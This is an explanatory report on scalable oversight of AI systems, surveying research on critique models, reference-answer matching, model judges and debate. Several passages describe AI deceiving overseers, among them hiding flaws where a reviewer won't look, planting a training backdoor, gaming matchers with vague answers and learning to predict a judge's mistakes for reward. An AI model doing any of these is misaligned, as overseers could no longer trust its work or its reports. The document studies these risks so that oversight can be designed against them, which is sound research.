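Most of the everyday examples involve work by people who weren't trying to fool the person checking it, or who faced penalties if caught. An AI trained on an overseer's verdicts may learn to hide flaws instead of avoiding them. Leike acknowledges that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate, though he thinks evaluating it might still be easier than generating it. His example is training code that looks normal but plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, only by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would approve the code.

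Leike also worries about checks that can't use feedback from the real world. Programmers usually run code to find out whether it works, but an overseer can't safely run code that might break out of its test environment. He suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw by reading it.

Whoever hides a flaw has an advantage over the reviewer because they need only one hiding place. Suppose an AI hides a flaw in one line of a 10,000-line program, and the reviewer has time to check 2,000 lines thoroughly. If the reviewer picks lines at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 20%. If the AI can predict which lines the reviewer will check, it can put the flaw in a different line, and the chance is close to zero.

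One response is to have another AI look for flaws and report them. The reviewer then has to confirm a specific claim about a specific line, which is usually much easier than searching the whole program. Saunders and colleagues tested an early version of this at OpenAI in 2022 by training models to critique answers. Leike reports that the critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they did alone. He calls this surprisingly strong for a model that wasn't superhuman, on a task that wasn't hard for people. He also reports that the models could describe most of the flaws they could detect, but that the gap between detecting and describing flaws didn't shrink in larger models.

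Critiques make it easier to confirm that a flaw exists, but not that none remain, because the critic may have missed some. If a program has ten flaws and the critic finds eight, the reviewer can confirm and fix all eight and still approve a program with two flaws.

A critic may also be unable to prove a real flaw. Suppose an AI claims that a very large number is prime. A critic can run a statistical test that shows it is not, but may have no practical way to find the numbers that divide it. Leike replies that people can learn how the test works and accept the result as evidence. He is more concerned about cases in which an AI has a reliable intuition but can't explain it. He proposes rejecting any work that depends on claims the AI can't support. This means giving up some good work, and he accepts that the loss could be substantial.

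Rejecting whatever is hard to check protects overseers only when they realise it is hard to check. Another commenter on Wentworth's post argues that work is dangerous when a reviewer wrongly feels sure about it, not when it leaves them unsure, and expects such mistakes to be rare with a good reviewer. That may be true of code written by colleagues, but an AI trained on a reviewer's verdicts isn't rewarded for work with flaws that leave the reviewer unsure, so the flaws that remain after training are likely to be in work the reviewer wrongly feels sure about.

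## Answering first, or checking against a reference answer

An overseer can judge an AI's answer to the dice question by comparing it with another answer, such as 52%. How well this works depends on whether the 52% came from someone who knows the answer or from the overseer's own attempt.

### Comparing an answer with a trusted one

Chandak and colleagues call the first version answer matching. A model answers a question without seeing any options, and a second model, the matcher, checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. The matcher only has to recognise the right answer when it is written differently, so it doesn't need to solve the problem.

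To test this, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems in MATH, where software can establish whether an answer is right, and compared several grading methods with the software's verdicts. They measured agreement by Scott's π:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which two sets of verdicts agree, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If *m* is the share of answers judged right, averaged over the two sets, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

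For the careful overseer from the opening section, Pₒ is 0.81 and *m* is 0.725 (the average of 70% and 75%), so Pₑ is 0.60 and π is about 0.52. For the overseer who accepts everything, π is −0.18.

| Method | What it compares with the software's verdict | π |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) with the reference | Its verdict on the written answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) with the reference | Its verdict on the written answer | 0.97 |
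| DeepSeek v3 without the reference | Its verdict on the written answer | 0.72 |
| Option-by-option verification | Whether Qwen2.5-7B accepted only the right option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | Whether Qwen2.5-7B picked the right option | 0.26 |

When about half the answers are right, a π of 0.97 means agreement on roughly 98.5% of them, and a π of 0.72 means agreement on roughly 86%. A small model with the reference answer therefore graded much better than a model 400 times its size without it.

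The last two rows show how well a model's success in another format predicts whether its written answer is right, not how skilled a judge is. For multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were false positives, where the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. Since about 52% of its written answers were right, these figures imply that false positives occurred on about 29% of the problems, and that the model wrote a right answer but picked a wrong option on about 5%.

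Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and had people grade the answers. Matchers again did far better than judges without a reference, and some agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

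The human graders also compared answers with the reference, so an error in the reference would have misled both them and the matchers. The results show that models are good at comparing answers, provided the reference is right.

### What current judges lose without a reference

Models have improved greatly since that experiment, but a reference answer still makes a large difference on some questions. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain type of device. They calculated the right answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six AI systems answered every question, and 20.4% of their answers were right.

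| What Opus 5.5 saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Passages and database queries the system had used | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |

Cohen's κ has the same form as Scott's π but calculates chance agreement slightly differently. The passages barely helped, because eight extracts can't establish a median across hundreds of papers. With them, the judge estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, which was almost exactly right, but only because it accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones.

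Unlike the judges in the earlier experiment, Opus 5.5 was more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one, except when judging the system that could query the database, which was also by far the most accurate. Without a reference answer, Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that relied on retrieved text. Seeing the queries reduced the rate to 26.0%, since they sometimes revealed a mistake such as calculating a mean instead of a median. Seeing the reference answer reduced it to 0.8%. Han and colleagues didn't test a judge that could calculate its own answer by querying the database.

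Models still make mistakes when they can check an answer against a reference. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, had models judge 2,000 answers, half of them right. Qwen3-32B was 96% accurate with the reference and 79% without it, while one very small model scored 44% either way. On a harder set of answers that had divided five good judges, the best models reached only 88% with the reference. Judges often rejected right answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified.

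These mistakes matter because developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that match a reference. When Yan and colleagues trained a small model this way, it improved more with more accurate matchers, and weak matchers could make it worse.

### When the judge writes the reference

A judge without a trusted answer can try the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compared this with using human-written references on questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. The table shows the judges' agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement.

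| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer, and using their own answers as references helped little. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that such references help only when the judge can answer the question. Llama's results suggest the opposite, although the margins of error are wide. The benefit of a human-written reference is much clearer. When given one, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human graders more than GPT-4o did when given model-written references.

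Model-written references can also be wrong without anyone noticing. MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 for mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, so a matcher that follows it will reject every right answer to that question.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on 21 sets of tasks and found a weaker link between answering and judging. After they controlled for whether the answer under review was right, the correlation between a judge's success at answering and its success at judging was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. One reason is that judges accepted too many wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. A judge that accepts nearly every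 answer will be correct about most right answers, whether or not it could have produced them.

Judges also failed to make use of their own correct answers. On MMLU-Pro questions that a judge had answered correctly and the other model had not, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60%. A judge should have caught most of the other model's mistakes by comparing the two answers.

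Giving judges their own answers as references raised the correlation between how well they answer questions and how well they judge answers by about 0.35 on average. Comparison also makes a judge fail where its own answer is wrong, so the higher correlation doesn't mean that judging improved overall. On MMLU-Pro, using self-generated references beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ elsewhere. The stronger correlation lets a developer choose a judge by how well it answers questions of the same kind.

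### Judges who overrule the reference

A judge with its own view of the answer may trust that view over the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced right references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they saw, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed.

With the original references, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers to a set of science questions correctly. When the researchers replaced the references with answers from other questions, its accuracy fell to 49.8%, no better than guessing. Larger models did not reliably follow the references more closely. However, GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points on any dataset, so this may be a smaller problem for current models.

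The loss almost disappeared when the new reference matched what a judge already believed, so the judges could follow the instructions in those cases. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on the science questions from 49 to 66 points when the references came from other questions, but reduced it from 22 to 18 points when the references were plausible.

Overruling such references may be reasonable. One of them named someone who isn't a footballer as the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper, and a careful human grader would suspect a mistake. Some overruling would be useful with references as unreliable as MT-Bench's. But a judge that overrules silently isn't doing what the developer thinks it is, and it will be wrong whenever the reference contains something the judge doesn't know. It would be safer to have judges report the conflict and let someone check the reference.

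### Rejecting every answer that differs

Suppose a judge gets 60% of questions right and rejects every AI answer that differs from their own. Each question has one right answer, and the judge's mistakes are independent of the AI's. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers as the AI improves.

| AI accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Rejections that are correct |
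|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 | 40 | 72% | 60% |
| 80% | 320 | 20 | 66% | 36% |
| 95% | 380 | 5 | 61.5% | 11% |

The judge rejects 40% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, however accurate the AI is. A more accurate AI gives more right answers, so the judge wrongly rejects more of its answers. Once the AI is more than about 69% accurate, accepting every answer would produce more correct verdicts than the judge does.

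In training, this rule would discourage the AI from being more accurate than the judge. An AI that is right 95% of the time would earn a reward for only 57.5% of its answers. If it learned to predict what the judge would say, mistakes included, it would earn a reward every time.

Agreement between the AI and the judge is still evidence that an answer is right. When the AI is 80% accurate, it agrees with the judge on 500 of the 1,000 questions, and 480 of those shared answers are right. On the other 500, the AI is right 320 times, the judge 120 times and neither 60 times. A developer could accept the shared answers and send the rest to someone else, instead of treating each disagreement as the AI's mistake.

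This works much less well if the judge and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is still 80% accurate, but the judge is also wrong on all 200 questions the AI gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on three quarters of these, the judge accepts 150 wrong answers instead of 20.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would choose the same option about 65% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3) if their answers were independent. If they choose the same option 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

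Nine judge models then graded other models' written answers without a reference answer. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

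The likely explanation is that a judge misses mistakes it would make itself, although a shared writing style could also play a part. Choosing a judge from another developer may not avoid the problem. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A trusted reference answer should help, and Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that the matchers favoured their own answers.

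### Thinking before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict is a weaker version of answering first, because the judge has already seen what the AI wrote. Kenton and colleagues tried this with model judges in their debate and consultancy experiments, and it tended to lower accuracy or make no significant difference. They suggest that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the stronger models. If so, thinking independently can lower accuracy when the judge is less capable than the AI, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

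People can also be too quick to accept an AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs for making people think for themselves. In one, people decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their decision. Together, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

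Deciding first can also make people discount good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This is a milder form of rejecting every answer that differs from one's own, and it does more harm as the AI improves.

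People don't always stick with their first answers. In the Dutch medical courses, students who wrote their answers first still did slightly better when they later saw the options. But they knew one of the options was right, and an overseer who disagrees with an AI has no such guarantee.

### Questions without a usable reference

When an AI knows more than anyone else about a question, nobody can supply a trusted answer. Developers can still use references on questions that people can answer, and hope that what the AI learns from them carries over to the rest. Sometimes they can also obtain a reference by putting in far more work than an ordinary judge could, as Han and colleagues did by calculating answers from thousands of records. But a judge's accuracy with a reference is weak evidence of its accuracy without one.

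Many questions also have more than one right answer. Suppose a question has four equally good answers, and the AI and the judge each choose one at random. A judge who accepts only their own answer will reject the AI's 75% of the time, even though both are always right. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions, including many in law, psychology and history, because the questions were too vague without the options or had several right answers. They note that matching is also a poor fit for translation, summaries, proofs and code.

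For some tasks, a reference answer makes the judge's work harder. If the task is to draw a network in which the shortest route between two points has five steps, many different networks are correct. Checking the length of the shortest route is much easier than comparing the network with every correct one.

An AI may also learn to exploit the comparison with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could pass by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. If "48% or 52%" counts as a match for 52%, the AI gets credit without choosing between them, so a developer who trains on such verdicts would need to require a single final answer.

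## Debates between two fixed answers

An overseer who has no trusted reference answer can still hear arguments for different answers. In the standard debate experiment, researchers pair the right answer to a question with a wrong one and assign an AI or a person to argue for each. A judge who doesn't know which is right then picks one. The judge therefore answers a two-option multiple-choice question.

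### One debate from question to verdict

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates with people in every role. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the judge knew to be genuine.

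One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

1. Debater A quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents are arrested and say that a Russian framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B.
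2. A explained how the arrest fitted Pashkov's plan, while B gave more evidence that the Soviets and Cubans were allies. The judge moved to 60% for A and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans.
3. A quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and pointed out that B's evidence all came from earlier in the story. B didn't contest this. The judge ended the debate at 99% for A, which was right.

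The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue. Before that deduction, stopping after the first round would have scored −1.74, compared with −0.01 for the final verdict. Stopping early was a common mistake, and judges had decided after one round in 25% of the debates they got wrong.

Another judge considered the same question in a consultancy, with a consultant assigned to defend B. This judge also saw both answers and asked what evidence someone defending A would use. The consultant mentioned the arrest but described it as the capture of Pashkov's partners, and the judge did not reach the right answer.

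### What the two-option format gives the judge

Because one of the two answers must be right, a debater can win just by discrediting the other answer, without proving their own.

This guarantee also helps judges in consultancy. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. They suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie gave judges strong evidence that its answer was wrong. But a failed argument for one answer is evidence for the other only because the judge knows that one of them is right.

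The judge also sees only one wrong answer, which may be easy to reject. Suppose a question has three wrong options. The most tempting would beat the right answer in 40% of debates, and the other two would each do so in 10%. With the same judge and debaters, measured accuracy will be 60% if the researcher always uses the most tempting option and 80% if the researcher picks a wrong option at random. Kenton and colleagues picked theirs at random. Michael and colleagues used the wrong option that readers of the story most often named as the best distractor.

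The drawback of fixing two answers is that the judge can't say "neither" or "both". Letting the judge report probabilities doesn't solve this, because the two probabilities have to add up to 100%. A judge who is sure that both answers are wrong would presumably report 50% for each, as would a judge who has no idea which is right.

### Experiments with hidden information

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) originally proposed, in *AI safety via debate*, that both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one. They fixed the sides only for their experiments, reasoning that if an honest player beats any liar, a debater trained to win would become honest.

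Their main experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each. With six random pixels, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing six pixels in total, and the judge decided which of the two digits was more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of images. A win required beating all nine possible lies, so the judge's 50% chance of guessing right between two digits doesn't explain the high figure.

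When the liar didn't have to name a digit and the judge could pick any of the ten, the figure fell to 74.4%. About half of the improvement over random pixels therefore depended on making the liar commit to one digit in advance. This commitment stops the liar from switching to another digit and lets the honest player choose pixels that rule out the one named.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested written arguments using QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues point out that these judges could read the text themselves for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters.

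In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the text completely and let debates continue until the judge was satisfied. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The best achievable accuracy was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, since the consultancies began months after the debates and involved a different mix of people.

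Debate's advantage also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants defended the wrong answer, judges' overall accuracy of 74% with consultants implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer. If consultants had been right nine times in ten, judges would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more than in debate. This assumes judges would have trusted the consultants no more than before.

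With GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did and often repeated quotes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any arguments. But the arguments themselves may not have caused the improvement. Kenton and colleagues note that judges in this study did better with verified quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together, and that extra rounds made no difference. If so, the debaters helped mainly by finding relevant quotes in the text.

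### When the judge has all the information

Hiding a text from the judge poorly represents the gap between people and a more capable AI, because the AI may reason better from the same information. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which had a text hidden from the judge. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one used questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants, and four models served as judges. Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge in each protocol to answer only "1" or "2".

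Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all kinds of task. A more demanding test compares debate with a judge who sees the same two options but no arguments. Both judges choose between the same answers, so any difference in accuracy must come from the debate.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly, hidden text | Debate compared with answering directly, nothing hidden (text-only tasks) |
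|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most relevant judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. The results for these two judges are one small improvement and one difference that could be due to chance. The models are also old, and nobody had trained them to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect such training would help.

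Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect, which is worrying for a method that relies on debaters exposing each other's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also read 12 logic-problem debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw. Debate therefore still depends on the judge being able to recognise the mistakes that debaters point out.

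### Judges who start with false beliefs

The judges who couldn't see the stories began with no opinion, but Carro and colleagues studied 507 decisions by people who often had one. The researchers first asked each person a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and balanced the groups so that roughly half the people were wrong. Each person then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research into such flights and then concluded they weren't viable.

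After this first choice, judges either read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. They then chose again.

| Experiment | Right before | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
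| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, mostly because many judges held false beliefs about the general topic. Of the 47 judges who were right about the topic, 61.7% chose the true statement, compared with 20% of the 45 who were wrong. A false general belief lowers accuracy more than a true one raises it, as the supersonic example shows. Someone who thinks these aircraft don't exist has to reject the true statement, since flights that never happened can't be banned, but someone who knows they exist could still believe either statement.

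Chance probably contributed too. In the other four experiments, judges who were wrong about the topic chose the true statement 30% to 38% of the time, and overall accuracy started at about 50%.

The debate group's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests). Of its 92 judges, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Random switching would also be expected to improve accuracy, because more judges started out wrong than right, but only 13 or 14 of the 23 switches would then have been to the right answer. Debate therefore seems to have corrected some mistakes, though the judges' final accuracy of 57.6% was not clearly better than a coin toss (95% confidence interval about 47% to 68%).

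In consultancy, 16 of 80 judges switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar problem when judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate. Judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, both among those with mainstream views and among those sceptical of the scientific consensus.

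In the third experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether judges learned something general from a debate by asking them a related question afterwards. After a debate about the 1970s policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as in ordinary debate, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% is not significantly above chance and the true difference from ordinary debate could plausibly be as large as 15 points.

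Combining verdicts looks more promising. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion added little (see table). Developers could also keep only confident verdicts. In the pooled debate data, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts, but keeping only those meant discarding almost three quarters of the total.

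Model judges had mixed results when they used their own knowledge.

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate had little room to improve their accuracy and could still reduce it.

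Carro and colleagues also told models to adopt a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that stuck to its false belief may just have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

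### When neither answer is right, or both are

Suppose the two answers to the dice question are 48% and 67%. One debater shows that 67% comes from counting some outcomes twice, and the other shows that 48% is the chance of rolling no sixes. Both criticisms are correct, but the judge still has to pick a winner. A developer who trains a model on the verdict will reward a wrong answer whichever one the judge picks.

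Experiments that guarantee a right answer can't measure how often both answers would be wrong in practice. Suppose a judge is 84% accurate when exactly one answer is right, and a developer uses that judge on 100 questions, 20 of which have two wrong answers. The judge will pick a right answer about 67 times and a wrong one about 33 times, which is about twice the 16% error rate found in testing.

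Pairs in which both answers have some merit cause a different problem. In one of Carro and colleagues' pairs, the true statement is that a project between the US Army and the University of Hawai'i aims to treat injured soldiers with 3D bioprinting. The false one is that it aims to scale up the manufacture of military equipment with 3D printing, but an army could easily be doing both. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

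Debaters can exploit this kind of ambiguity. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about common misconceptions in which the judge chose wrongly. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by telling judges to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as right. The debaters, who had read the stories, rated that answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and as wrong or probably wrong another 3% of the time. The instruction gives every question a definite answer, but it leaves judges partly guessing what the author was thinking, and when a person asks an AI for advice, no author has marked an answer as right.

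Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding debaters who admit ignorance and can show that the question is too hard to settle. This would require letting debaters choose their own positions instead of assigning them answers, and the judge would have to guard against debaters who claim that nothing can ever be settled.

### Turning answers into yes-or-no claims

Defenders of the two-sided format can reply that any answer can be restated as a claim that is true or false. The judge then hears one debater argue that the chance is 67% and the other argue that it isn't, instead of choosing between 48% and 67%. Exactly one of the debaters is right. Theoretical work on debate often uses this format. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the judge decides a yes-or-no question, with one debater trying to get a "yes" and the other a "no".

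This also helps when both answers have merit. The judge could hear one debate on whether Pashkov wanted a scapegoat and another on whether he wanted to cause trouble for the Americans, and answer "yes" to both.

The first drawback is that the judge now has to verify a single answer, which is harder than choosing between answers when one is guaranteed to be right. Good arguments could help with either task, but accuracy measured with two rival answers doesn't show how well the judge would do when answering "yes" or "no" about one.

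A "no" also leaves the original question unanswered. To find the chance of a six to the nearest percent, a developer could hold a debate on each of the 101 possible values, or halve the range with each debate by asking whether the chance is above a certain figure. Halving takes up to seven debates. If each verdict has an independent 84% chance of being right, all seven will be right only 30% of the time.

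Finally, the verdict can depend on how the claim is worded. For a program with one harmless bug, "This code is safe" is false if "safe" means free of bugs, but true if it means that nobody can use the code to steal data. A judge comparing two programs could at least say which was safer, but when the debate is about a single claim, the developer has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. The debaters will argue over anything the definition leaves open.

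## Debates over an answer the AI wrote

Outside experiments, an AI gives the answer it thinks best, and the overseer decides whether to accept it. The overseer therefore verifies one answer instead of selecting between two that the AI was assigned to debate. The wrong answers also mostly come on hard questions, because that is where an AI choosing its own answer tends to make mistakes, whereas an experimenter can assign it a wrong answer to an easy question.

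### Letting the AI choose its side

In open consultancy, a single AI argues for the answer it would choose. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested an early, related setup in which people could question a chat model before answering multiple-choice questions. On exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, which scored at most 66% by itself. On questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. People therefore corrected some of the model's mistakes. They found it useful to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself.

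Participants also accepted some false claims that sounded confident. On 84 exam questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% but was right on only 81% of them. They made these errors even though they learned the right answer after each question, an advantage that real overseers lack.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which an opponent has to defend the other answer. They reused their debates with assigned sides, picking the AI whose side matched the answer it gave when asked directly. The AI chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

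Judges tended to side with a lone consultant whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at noticing wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones, and overall accuracy didn't improve. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on the hidden-text tasks, and debate at best matched it on the others.

Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose the AI is right on 84 of 100 questions.

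| | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | Correct verdicts | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77 | 1.6 of 16 |
| Open debate | 85% | 60% | 78 | 6.4 of 16 |

The judge catches four times as many mistakes in debate as in the other protocol, but it also rejects more right answers, which offsets most of the gain in correct verdicts. Accepting every answer would give 84 correct verdicts, more than the judge reaches under either protocol, so a developer has a reason to use debate here only if catching mistakes matters more than overall accuracy.

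Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate on wrong answers the consultant had chosen than on wrong answers in general. For right answers, it made little difference whether the consultant had chosen them. They suggest this is because the questions the AI gets wrong are harder. If so, experiments that assign sides would overestimate how often judges catch real mistakes.

### From choosing an answer to writing one

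In open debate, the judge still picks between two answers, so if the AI chooses the wrong one, its opponent defends the right one. When the AI writes its own answer, the right answer may never come up. For example, if an AI says the chance of getting at least one six in four rolls of a die is 67%, a critic can object that this counts some outcomes twice. The judge can then reject the answer without anyone mentioning the correct figure, 52%.

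A flaw in the argument is also less decisive than in a debate between two fixed answers, because an AI can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a judge who finds a flaw may then have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than spotting a mistake.

Answers the AI wrote are also harder for researchers to grade, because no answer key lists everything an AI might write. For code, researchers usually run tests, which can be wrong. In early experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced the increase to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task described a series of dates from 1 to 10 January, inclusive. Both debaters wrote programs that returned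 ten dates, and the judge accepted them, but the test required nine. An AI-assisted review found problems in 57% of the benchmark's tasks, and the team used other benchmarks for its main experiments.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In those experiments, Elasky and colleagues had one AI, the proposer, write a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was right. Consultancy worked the same way but without the critic. The judge always saw the whole problem.

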